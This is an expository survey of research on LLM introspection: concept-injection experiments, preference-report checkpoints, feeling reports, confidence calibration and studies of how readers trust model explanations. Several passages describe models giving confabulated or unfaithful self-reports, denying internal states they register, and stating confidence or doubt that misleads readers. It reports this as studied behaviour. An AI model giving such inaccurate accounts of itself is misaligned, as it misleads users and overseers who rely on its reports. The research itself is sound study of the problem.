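If a chatbot answers "What are you thinking about?" with "I keep coming back to the sea", the user can't check the answer, and further questions only produce more text of the same kind. Probes and activation descriptions give researchers some idea of what a network represents, but both are uncertain too. In 2025, Lindsey put a known concept into the network, left the text unchanged and asked the model what it noticed, so that the model's report could be compared with the planted concept. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) calls the method "a kind of targeted digital neurosurgery".

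### How concept injection works

To find the activation pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for the same request with other words leaves roughly what is specific to bread:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \bar{h}_{\text{other words}}$$

The model then reads a message explaining that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in some trials. The message ends by asking whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, the software adds the pattern to the activations at one layer:

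$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. In control trials the software adds nothing.

A second model grades the replies. To count as a success, a reply must be coherent, name the right concept and report an injection before mentioning that concept. The order matters because a model pushed towards a word tends to write it, and could then notice its own odd text. In one failure, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

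The grading reflects Lindsey's four criteria for introspection, which are accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. Internality means that the model doesn't work out the state from words it has already written. Metacognitive representation means that the model has an internal record of being in the state, which the network stimulated to say "love" in the earlier example lacked. A yes-or-no question helps test for this record because a tendency to write "bread" doesn't by itself produce the word "yes", so some further step must link the two. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and did not find the representation itself.

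### One success in five

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer. In Opus 4.1, that layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. No production model reported an injection in 100 control trials.

With these figures, a "yes" is much more informative than a "no". Suppose half of all trials contain an injection and the model reports 20% of them. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so a "yes" is right at least 87% of the time (0.20 divided by 0.23). After a "no", there is still a 44% chance that the trial contained an injection (0.80 divided by 1.80).

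Lindsey checked several simpler explanations. To see whether the injection made the model say "yes" to anything, he asked it unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the injection did not increase "yes" answers. He also changed the instructions to let the model write about any concept it liked after answering "no", so that it didn't have to claim to detect a thought to write about bread. It still detected 18% of injections. In a separate test of whether models mistake the injection for text, Claude models could often name a word injected while they read an unrelated sentence and also repeat the sentence exactly.

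The low false-alarm rate depends on the question, though. The results were much weaker when Lindsey asked Opus 4.1, without explaining the experiment, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", which is closer to what a user might ask. The answer was yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one, so with equal numbers of both, a "yes" would be right only about two thirds of the time. Only 2 of the 50 replies after an injection contained a hint of what the concept was.

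Post-training also matters. Models with only pretraining raised many false alarms, and none did better than chance. Some variants of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also raised many false alarms, although other variants outperformed the corresponding product versions.

Even when a model correctly reports an injected concept, the experiment verifies only part of its reply. After an injection of "constellations", Opus 4.1 correctly reported a thought about constellations and added, in the same sincere tone, that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared "vividly" in its processing. The experiment confirms the first claim but does not test the vividness.

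### A "no" that hides a signal

A model can fail this test even when the relevant information is present in its intermediate layers. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues described earlier, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B almost always denied an injection, but it was far more likely to report one after reading a document about how models might access their earlier states. To trace the signal, the researchers applied the model's final step to each intermediate layer, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. The signal appeared at about layer 48 of 64. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

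Other results from the same study make it doubtful that the document taught the model how to look inward. When the researchers asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the model's accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text, where guessing gives 50%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy on the original question from 75.2% to 37.9%. The vague question is also easier to answer without introspection, since an active concept may lead the model to say that a concept is salient.

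A tendency to deny unusual internal states may explain the missing signal. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite an experiment in which Macar and colleagues weakened an internal pattern linked to refusals in Gemma 3 27B. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Nobody has tested whether the same mechanism operates in the Qwen model. Still, these results give users good reason not to assume that a model checked its internal state before saying "I don't notice anything unusual."

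### Detecting an injection and guessing "apple"

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most favorable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of usable replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Neither model falsely reported an injection in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

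Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant things. A model that could partly read the concept should instead guess something close to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it was, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do when they explain their behavior.

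In the standard test, the software keeps adding the pattern while the model writes, which makes the correct word more likely whether or not the model has recognized anything. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, correct naming dropped sharply. In another version, they introduced the concept earlier in the conversation by making the model's first reply "Bread." instead of "Ok." This raised Qwen's correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection by up to 11.4. Detecting an injection and naming the concept therefore seem to rely on partly different processes.

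Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model had more access to the content of an injected concept. They injected the concept, removed the pattern, and then had the model pick the concept from a shuffled list. In the best condition, the model's intermediate layers gave "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was correct. The layers never gave the correct answer for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that a concept can remain in the network and affect a choice without the model recognizing it as injected, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

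The 53.9% figure is also weaker evidence of detection than it appears. At many layers, the injection made models just as likely to say that *another* model had received one. Even at a setting chosen to avoid this problem, Qwen answered "yes" in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself, which is evidence of detection beyond a general tendency to accept strange claims, though that tendency probably explains some of the "yes" answers.

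Two online critiques go further. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, which covers one of the same models, reports that no reply met Lindsey's full standard. It also discusses "causal bypassing", Morris and Plunkett's term for an intervention that causes an accurate report without acting through the internal state. For example, an injection might plant "bread" and separately make the model more likely to answer "yes". *Introspection or entropy?* tests for this by comparing the injection's effect on the introspection question with its effect on unrelated factual questions. It argues that current open models do not meet the stricter conditions for introspection.

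### Unusual prompts and unusual states

Another possibility is that models react to anything unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding a third kind of trial. They left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. If a model monitors its internal states for tampering, it should distinguish such a prompt from an injection.

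Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected injections fairly well when they could choose only between "injection" and "nothing", but they often classified the obsessive prompts as injections. When the researchers added an option for manipulation through text, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues also argue that a correct answer would not be enough. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever overall activity passed a threshold. It would detect many injections through a direct causal path but have no representation of its own states. They want evidence of a separate process that represents something about the model's ordinary processing, such as "my answer was a guess".

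Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can be introspection under Lindsey's criteria, provided that the report is grounded and internal and does not simply translate the state into words. The disagreement is partly about what counts as introspection. A report that says only "something is unusual" may be grounded, but "someone has injected a thought" adds a claim about the source. Singh and colleagues' results give little reason to trust that claim from the models they tested, none of which was Claude.

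Zou and colleagues also ran a version of the task that was harder to pass just by saying "yes". They planted a concept at one of ten positions in a text, and the model had to give that position's label or answer "none". Averaged over different kinds of label, three small open models found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for random guessing. Planting random patterns of the same size did not work, nor did putting the concept's name into the text. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, the Llama model also named a position in about 87% of trials in which no concept had been planted.

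They then traced the answer to particular attention heads, the units within a layer that each look up information from earlier positions. A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer helped select which position it reported. When the researchers redirected the router heads to a different position, the model most often reported that position. When they reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the model tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still carried the position. So the network can contain the information a report needs while another part of it prevents the report.

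Developers may be able to train models to report planted states. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report injected concepts, including ones it had not seen in training. This shows that the skill transfers, but not that the model has the metacognitive representation Lindsey requires. Training may create a special-purpose detector for injections, which would not help the model answer an ordinary question such as "Why did you say that?"

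Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026) repeated several of these experiments on many models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller thinks other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in open models, and that researchers at the leading companies now have to show that their models are different. That seems right for the metacognitive claim. The evidence is good for the weaker claim that an internal change can affect a report without passing through the text, because the answers in these experiments changed while the text stayed the same.

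### Information an outsider doesn't have

A model can describe itself correctly without introspection if the answer is available elsewhere. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the hidden instructions that chat products normally supply. The models correctly named their family, such as Claude, but not their version. In a chat product, those instructions can supply the version. Users cannot see the instructions, so the correct answer looks to them like self-knowledge.

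A model may be able to pass a test based on its activations without reading them. Ji-An and colleagues divided sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some labeled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model succeeded, but Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier with access only to the input did at least as well. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

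A stricter test is whether a model can report on itself more accurately than an outsider with the same information. In 2024, Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first one's behavior. The first model predicted itself better, which they took as evidence of privileged access. Singh and colleagues accept that the model may have access an outsider lacks, but their earlier point applies here too: the model could silently work out its answer without monitoring anything.

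Song, Hu and Mahowald reached a more negative conclusion in 2025, when they studied what models say about their knowledge of language. Models tend to predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. After accounting for this similarity, the researchers found no extra advantage for self-prediction. Both results can be right because the studies used different comparisons. Binder and colleagues' model predicted itself better than a different model trained on its behavior did, while Song and colleagues asked whether a model could predict itself better than a nearly identical model could. Users have no nearly identical model to consult, so self-prediction could still be useful to them. But its accuracy would not show that the model had inspected the process behind any particular answer.

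Whether a model introspects when it reports its own sampling temperature depends on the definition of introspection. Comsa and Shanahan describe a model that correctly inferred its temperature after writing a short text. They count this as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the report. But anyone could make the same inference from how wild or cautious the text was. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, therefore propose that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their temperature experiments, models could appear to meet Comsa and Shanahan's definition while failing this one. Lindsey's internality criterion also excludes inferences a model makes from its own text.

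A model's stated confidence can reflect some information that the reader of a single reply lacks. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a factual question, whether they would get it right. On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed the models' accuracy. On other subjects, they mostly followed consistency, meaning how strongly a model favored one answer over the rest. Suppose a model would say in 95 of 100 conversations that Los Angeles is further west than Reno. Its "I'm fairly sure" could correctly reflect that consistency, but the answer would still be wrong because Reno is further west.

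### Two checkpoints that choose well, and one that can say why

Injected concepts are artificial and do not occur in ordinary conversations. Atkinson and colleagues planted something closer to a normal disposition, a preference that the model learned from examples. Their experiment clearly shows that equally capable models can give equally precise reports, only some of which are right.

They started with Qwen3-32B and had it make choices for 100 fictional characters. Prometheus might choose between hotels, for example, and Gregor Samsa between washing machines. Each option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. The better option was the one with the higher value of

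$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\, \frac{x_i - x_i^{\min}}{x_i^{\max} - x_i^{\min}}$$

where $p_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$, and the fraction places the option on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose Prometheus has a weight of 100 for room size and −60 for noise. If hotel A's room is larger by 0.3 on that scale and noisier by 0.4, and the hotels are otherwise equal, A is ahead by 100 × 0.3 − 60 × 0.4 = 6 points. The training examples showed only which option was right and never mentioned the weights.

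In a separate conversation, where the model could not see its earlier choices, the researchers asked it how heavily it weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. The target weights were random, so the model could not guess them from common sense about hotels. The researchers also estimated the weights the model actually used by fitting them to its choices. They then calculated two correlations, one between the actual and target weights, and one between the reported and actual weights. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

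They compared two checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training:

| Training steps | Match between choices and target preferences | Match between reports and the model's own choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The paper calls the second match "faithfulness". Here it counts as accuracy, because it compares what a report says with what the model does, without establishing what caused the report. A user who asked either checkpoint about Prometheus would get the same kind of answer, five numbers labeled with attribute names. The earlier checkpoint's good choices would even seem to support its numbers, although most of those numbers would be poor guides to the choices.

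No one had trained the later checkpoint to report its preferences. To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained additions to the network layer by layer. Removals affected the later checkpoint's behavior five or six layers earlier than they affected the first checkpoint's, which suggests that the later one stored the preferences earlier in the network. They propose that the parts of the network that put things into words can use information only if it is available early enough. A further experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, supports this. The model could not report its preferences accurately after they trained all 40 layers, but it did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

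### Telling the two apart from the inside

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a report is grounded, so the researchers looked for a shared cause. They froze each checkpoint and trained a small addition on top of it to learn one new character's preferences. This gave 32 pairs of models. The two models in a pair learned the same character from the same data, and both chose well, but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported its preferences accurately.

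For each model, they estimated how much every part of the small addition contributed to its choices, and did the same for its reports. This produced two long lists of scores, $a_{\text{choice}}$ and $a_{\text{report}}$, which they compared with

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a_{\text{choice}} \cdot a_{\text{report}}}{\lVert a_{\text{choice}} \rVert\, \lVert a_{\text{report}} \rVert}$$

The value is near 1 when the same parts matter for both choosing and reporting, and near 0 when the two sets of scores are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate group, the most important layer was 38 for both tasks. In the inaccurate group, it was 38 for reporting but 49 for choosing, so the reports apparently depended on something other than what drove the choices. Calculating these figures did not require anyone to read or understand the reports.

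An intervention supported the idea of a shared cause. The researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the model's behavior on the other task returned. In the models that reported accurately, 8 to 12 times fewer parts were enough to recover a given share of that behavior.

The method cannot yet show whether an individual model's report is grounded. The accurate group's scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.26. If they followed a bell curve, about one in six accurate reporters would score below 0.08, the average of the inaccurate group. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", whose report is right but does not come from the preference it describes. In addition, every accurate reporter came from the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one from the earlier checkpoint, so some of the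 difference in similarity could come from the extra training rather than from grounding.

A shared cause also does not show that the model observes its own process of choosing. Plunkett and colleagues, who devised the task with preferences for fictional characters, note that a model may store knowledge about its preferences and retrieve it when asked. That knowledge is enough to tell someone what the model will choose, as long as it stays correct. But the task's five fixed preference weights are much simpler than the influences on most answers, and a chat user has neither the network's weights nor a set of known preferences to check a report against.

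### Reports of feelings

Reports of feelings are the hardest case because nobody knows the correct answer. *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* discusses a user who was writing a romance with Claude. Claude's character welcomed a kiss, but when the user continued the scene, Claude stopped, explaining that it had been "fine with the buildup but got uncomfortable" with the more detailed description. Part of this is easy to check, since Claude did continue at first and then refuse. Something in the network must also have changed between the two replies, but it is unclear whether "uncomfortable" describes that change or is just the word a person would use for stopping there.

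Planting a state could answer part of this question. Researchers could strengthen the activity that leads to such refusals and see whether Claude mentions discomfort more often. If it did, the report would be grounded in that activity, but this would not show that the activity feels like anything. In Lindsey's experiments, some injections, such as one for "appreciation", led Opus 4.1 to claim an emotional response, and Lindsey notes that the design could not test those claims. Lederman and Mahowald's question about hands, where the answer is known, gives a reason for caution. Qwen has no hands, yet an injection made it claim that it felt as though it did. The descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate from activations cannot settle such questions either, because they can contain made-up details.

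Asking for a number makes a report look more like a measurement. Atkinson and colleagues' models also reported numbers, as weights, and the researchers could tell that these measured something only by comparing them with the models' choices. Without that comparison, the 1,000-step checkpoint's answers would have looked as good as later ones. Szeider's strain ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, had no independent measure to be compared with, and they fell after the use of a tool that was presented as resetting the model but did not. To find out what a strain rating measures, researchers would need to vary a relevant internal state by known amounts, keep the wording fixed, and check whether the rating changes with the state. A successful test would show that the rating tracks that state, but calling the state distress would require further argument.

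Training also makes an assistant's claims or denials of feelings weak evidence, because the assistant may have learned them as formulas. Training against false claims can suppress true ones as well, and training that makes a model more forthcoming can produce false reports. Both kinds of error appeared in experiments with injected concepts. The Qwen model studied by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues denied a change that its own layers registered, while some of Lindsey's less restricted Claude variants reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

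*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that GPT, Claude and Gemini models reliably described experiences when instructed to attend to their own processing. The models almost always denied having experiences when given comparison prompts, including ones that only raised the idea of consciousness. In Llama 70B, weakening internal features related to deception and role play sharply increased claims of experience, and strengthening those features reduced them.

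The result shows that the claims depend on identifiable internal features, but not that any of those features is an experience or that the model is reporting one. The denials could be the dishonest answers, or changing such features may weaken the assistant's trained habits. Without those habits, a model may fall back on the way people write about themselves, which often includes descriptions of experiences.

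*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* explains that people still care about the simpler tests because the better a system proves at introspection in general, the more reason there is to rely on what it says about its feelings. So far, the evidence does not suggest a general ability. In Opus 4.1, detecting an injected thought worked best about two thirds of the way through the network, whereas recognizing an unintended word depended on a layer just past the middle. Lindsey infers that different kinds of self-report use different mechanisms. A model's correct report of the injected thought "bread" is therefore little evidence about whether it is describing an internal state when it says "uncomfortable".

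## Experiments with readers: what people infer from confident and reasoned answers

A model's self-report misleads readers only if they believe it. In experiments with readers, participants judge a model's answers from the text, as users do, and researchers then compare these judgments with measurements the participants never see.

Confidence is the self-report users see most often, and it involves three quantities that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model is asked whether Reno is further west than Los Angeles, and the network gives "Yes" a probability of 0.52. The reply says "I'm fairly sure", and the reader ends up 85% convinced. The 0.52 is the model's internal confidence, "fairly sure" is its stated confidence, and the 85% is the reader's confidence. The reader sees only the sampled text, not the 0.52, and so has to judge from the words.

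### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Suppose a chatbot claims 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 35 of them right, which is 70%. On another 50 it claims 60% and gets 30 right, which is 60%. Its confidence is 20 points too high in one group and exactly right in the other, so the average error is 10 points, or 0.10. Researchers call this the expected calibration error:

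$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a group of answers with similar confidence, $N$ is the total number of answers, conf is the group's average confidence, and acc is the share of its answers that are right.

Confidence can be well calibrated and still not help a user decide which answers to check. The chatbot above got 65 of 100 questions right, so it would have had a calibration error of 0 if it had reported 65% confidence every time. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, usually with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

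### What readers miss

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how confident models were in their answers and how confident 301 participants in the United States were in those answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For the exam questions, a model's internal confidence was the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

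Each participant read the model's explanations for 40 answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. One question was about what two carts have in common after a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity and gave a fluent explanation about momentum.

In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the explanations the models normally write. The last column of the table comes from a later experiment.

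| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
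| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Readers who saw ordinary explanations were little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities distinguished them much more accurately, so the models had useful information that their explanations did not convey.

The calibration gap is less consistent. It was large for the exam questions, where readers mostly thought the models more accurate than they were, but small for trivia. It also depends on the choice of questions. The researchers picked ones that spread the model's confidence evenly, so GPT-4o mini got only 63% right, compared with 85% in a sample of 5,000 questions. Someone who assumes that a chatbot is usually right would have been closer to the truth on the larger sample. The AUC is less sensitive to this because it doesn't depend on the share of right answers.

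### Wording that readers believe

In the second experiment, the prompts told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of the probability they assigned to their answers. The statement came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers' confidence in the answers rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". Every question appeared with all three wordings across participants, so differences between the answers can't explain the effect.

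The models also gave reasons for the doubt they had to express. In one version of the cart question, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was not sure about velocity because the carts might move differently before and after the collision, then said a different option was correct. A reader could easily have taken the stated doubt for honest hesitation.

Longer explanations made readers more confident too, but no better at spotting errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

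Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matches the probability it assigns to its answer, by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations only when the probability was at most 0.65. Readers' calibration and discrimination improved for all three models, as the last column of the table shows. The researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on the same ratings, which inflates the improvement. But when they averaged the results over all the cutoffs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers still had an AUC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203, both better than with ordinary explanations.

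No participant used a chatbot that hedged reliably, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on its hedges. Matched wording also didn't help participants answer the exam questions themselves. They could recognize a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it, so users who can look things up would gain more from matched wording.

### How closely stated confidence follows internal confidence

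Readers can use information about confidence if a model's wording contains it. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested whether the wording of 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, contains this information in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The researchers compared token probabilities, agreement among ten sampled answers, verbal hedges and stated percentages.

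Token probabilities were the best calibrated overall, followed by agreement among samples, hedges, and finally stated percentages. The stated percentages tended to be multiples of 5 and were sometimes below 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess is right 25% of the time. Larger models were better calibrated, so these results may understate how well calibrated the leading chatbots are.

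The order changed when the models had to answer without options. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, both measures were very poorly calibrated, with errors of 0.537 for average token probability and 0.490 for hedges. Token probabilities also depend on wording, so they are a doubtful standard for free text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) argues more broadly that whether stated or token confidence looks better can depend on how researchers measure them, even for identical answers. Earlier comparisons had reached conflicting conclusions.

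A model's stated confidence can be nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. It also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that a model's activations represent stated confidence and the likelihood of being right along perpendicular directions. A model's activations could therefore indicate whether its answer is likely to be right even when its stated percentage does not.

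A statement of confidence can still be grounded when it agrees poorly with token probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered. The activations explained 27 percentage points of the variation in stated confidence beyond what token-based confidence explained, and 45 points of the variation in token-based confidence beyond what stated confidence explained. Both measures seem to capture only part of a richer internal signal. This fits the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that ratings reflect more than token probabilities.

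The signal in Gemma only weakly predicted whether an answer was right, with an AUC of 0.59. "I'm fairly sure" could therefore be a grounded report of the model's internal state, even if that state has little to do with whether the answer is correct. A model could also be well calibrated without checking its state while answering, if it had learned which topics it tends to get wrong and hedged on those. Users can judge from calibration how far to trust an answer, but not whether the model introspected.

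Readers also interpret expressions of confidence imprecisely. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers to give lower and upper limits for the confidence expressed in each of 80 answers per language. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi, so even if "fairly sure" perfectly reflected a model's numerical confidence, a reader would get only a rough idea of that number. Japanese readers gave lower values to confident wording than readers of the other languages did, and Italian and Hindi readers gave higher values to very hesitant wording. These comparisons are tentative because each language had only 7 to 10 readers with usable responses.

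### Which sentence mattered?

Readers seem to learn more from a reasoning trace than from a hedge, because they can follow how each step leads to the next. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can correctly identify which steps influence later ones. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for easy math problems, deleted one sentence and had the model regenerate a later one. They set the temperature to 0 to rule out changes from random sampling. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

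The 80 participants, all with university degrees, answered 50 questions. Each question showed four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target sentence. Participants also saw the beginning of the model's replacement sentence as a hint.

In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restated the problem, including the 60 meters, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model instead began writing about what it should find first.

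Participants were right 29% of the time on average, when guessing would give 25%. The best scored 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help, nor did a background in science or experience with AI. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed on a choice, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

The average combines two very different scores, 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. The second score is below chance, so participants' ordinary sense of what matters in an argument led them away from the right choice. With only about 25 questions per model, a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

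The test also defines influence narrowly. The 60 meters appeared in both the problem and the restatement, so the model could still find the number after the restatement was removed. A participant who chose the restatement might have been right about where the model normally got the number, but the test would mark the choice wrong. Some changes were also small. In a problem about a dance class, the target sentence "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" became one that began to calculate 25% of 16, which is the same calculation. The results show that people are bad at predicting how a sentence in a trace affects later sentences, not that they misunderstand how the model reached its final answer.

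### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates difficult physics, chemistry and math problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

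The researchers divided them into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw either the reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Answers judged correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
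| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the trace accepted more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Acceptance was 21 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones with the trace, 21 with arguments for and against, and 6 with the answer alone. Summaries also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The paper's table therefore does not support its conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against really help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

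The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among participants who saw only answers, compared with 41.9% for those shown traces and 40.9% for those shown arguments for and against. The paper attributes the high rate in the answer-only group to participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups had the same limitation.

Most of these differences are also too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size. Each group made about 200 judgments, so the rise in answers judged correct from 57.3% to 64.5% has a 95% margin of error of nearly 10 points. This assumes the judgments are independent, but those made by the same person are not, so the real margin is probably wider. The clearest difference is that people accepted 75.0% of right answers when shown a trace and 60.4% when shown no explanation, but even that needs to be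 confirmed in a larger study.

One-sided arguments remain the most worrying format, because readers accepted wrong answers most often when given them. Readers did so least often when given arguments both for and against, so that format seems worth testing further. It would also suit Sarkar's proposal that chatbots offer arguments instead of explaining themselves.

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, whereas the traces here may have made them better at it. The difference may be due to the participants. An explanation is more useful to someone who can check some of its steps, and these graduates had studied the subjects. They also had money at stake on every judgment.

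### A wrong answer and an ungrounded explanation

Most reader studies test whether people catch wrong answers, so they don't measure how often people believe ungrounded self-reports. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, answered 36 + 59 correctly but gave an unfaithful explanation. A reader who accepted the answer would have scored a point in these experiments, whether or not they believed the explanation. A model might also express real internal doubt about an answer that turns out to be right, and a reader who rejected the answer because of that doubt would lose a point.

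In their one question about process, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes most often (83.0%) for the one-sided argument, which a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written after seeing only the problem and the answer. They said yes least often (56.5%) for the actual trace, which can also be unfaithful but at least comes from the model that produced the answer. Participants were therefore most likely to feel they understood the model's process when the text came from a model that had no access to it.

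When people called a trace helpful, they judged its answer correct 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they did not. But they rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so they may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with help from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Some responses came with the model's ordinary explanation, and others with one it had been told to make false. Participants' trust did not differ significantly between the two when they rated responses one at a time, but they ranked the responses with false explanations lower when they compared them side by side.

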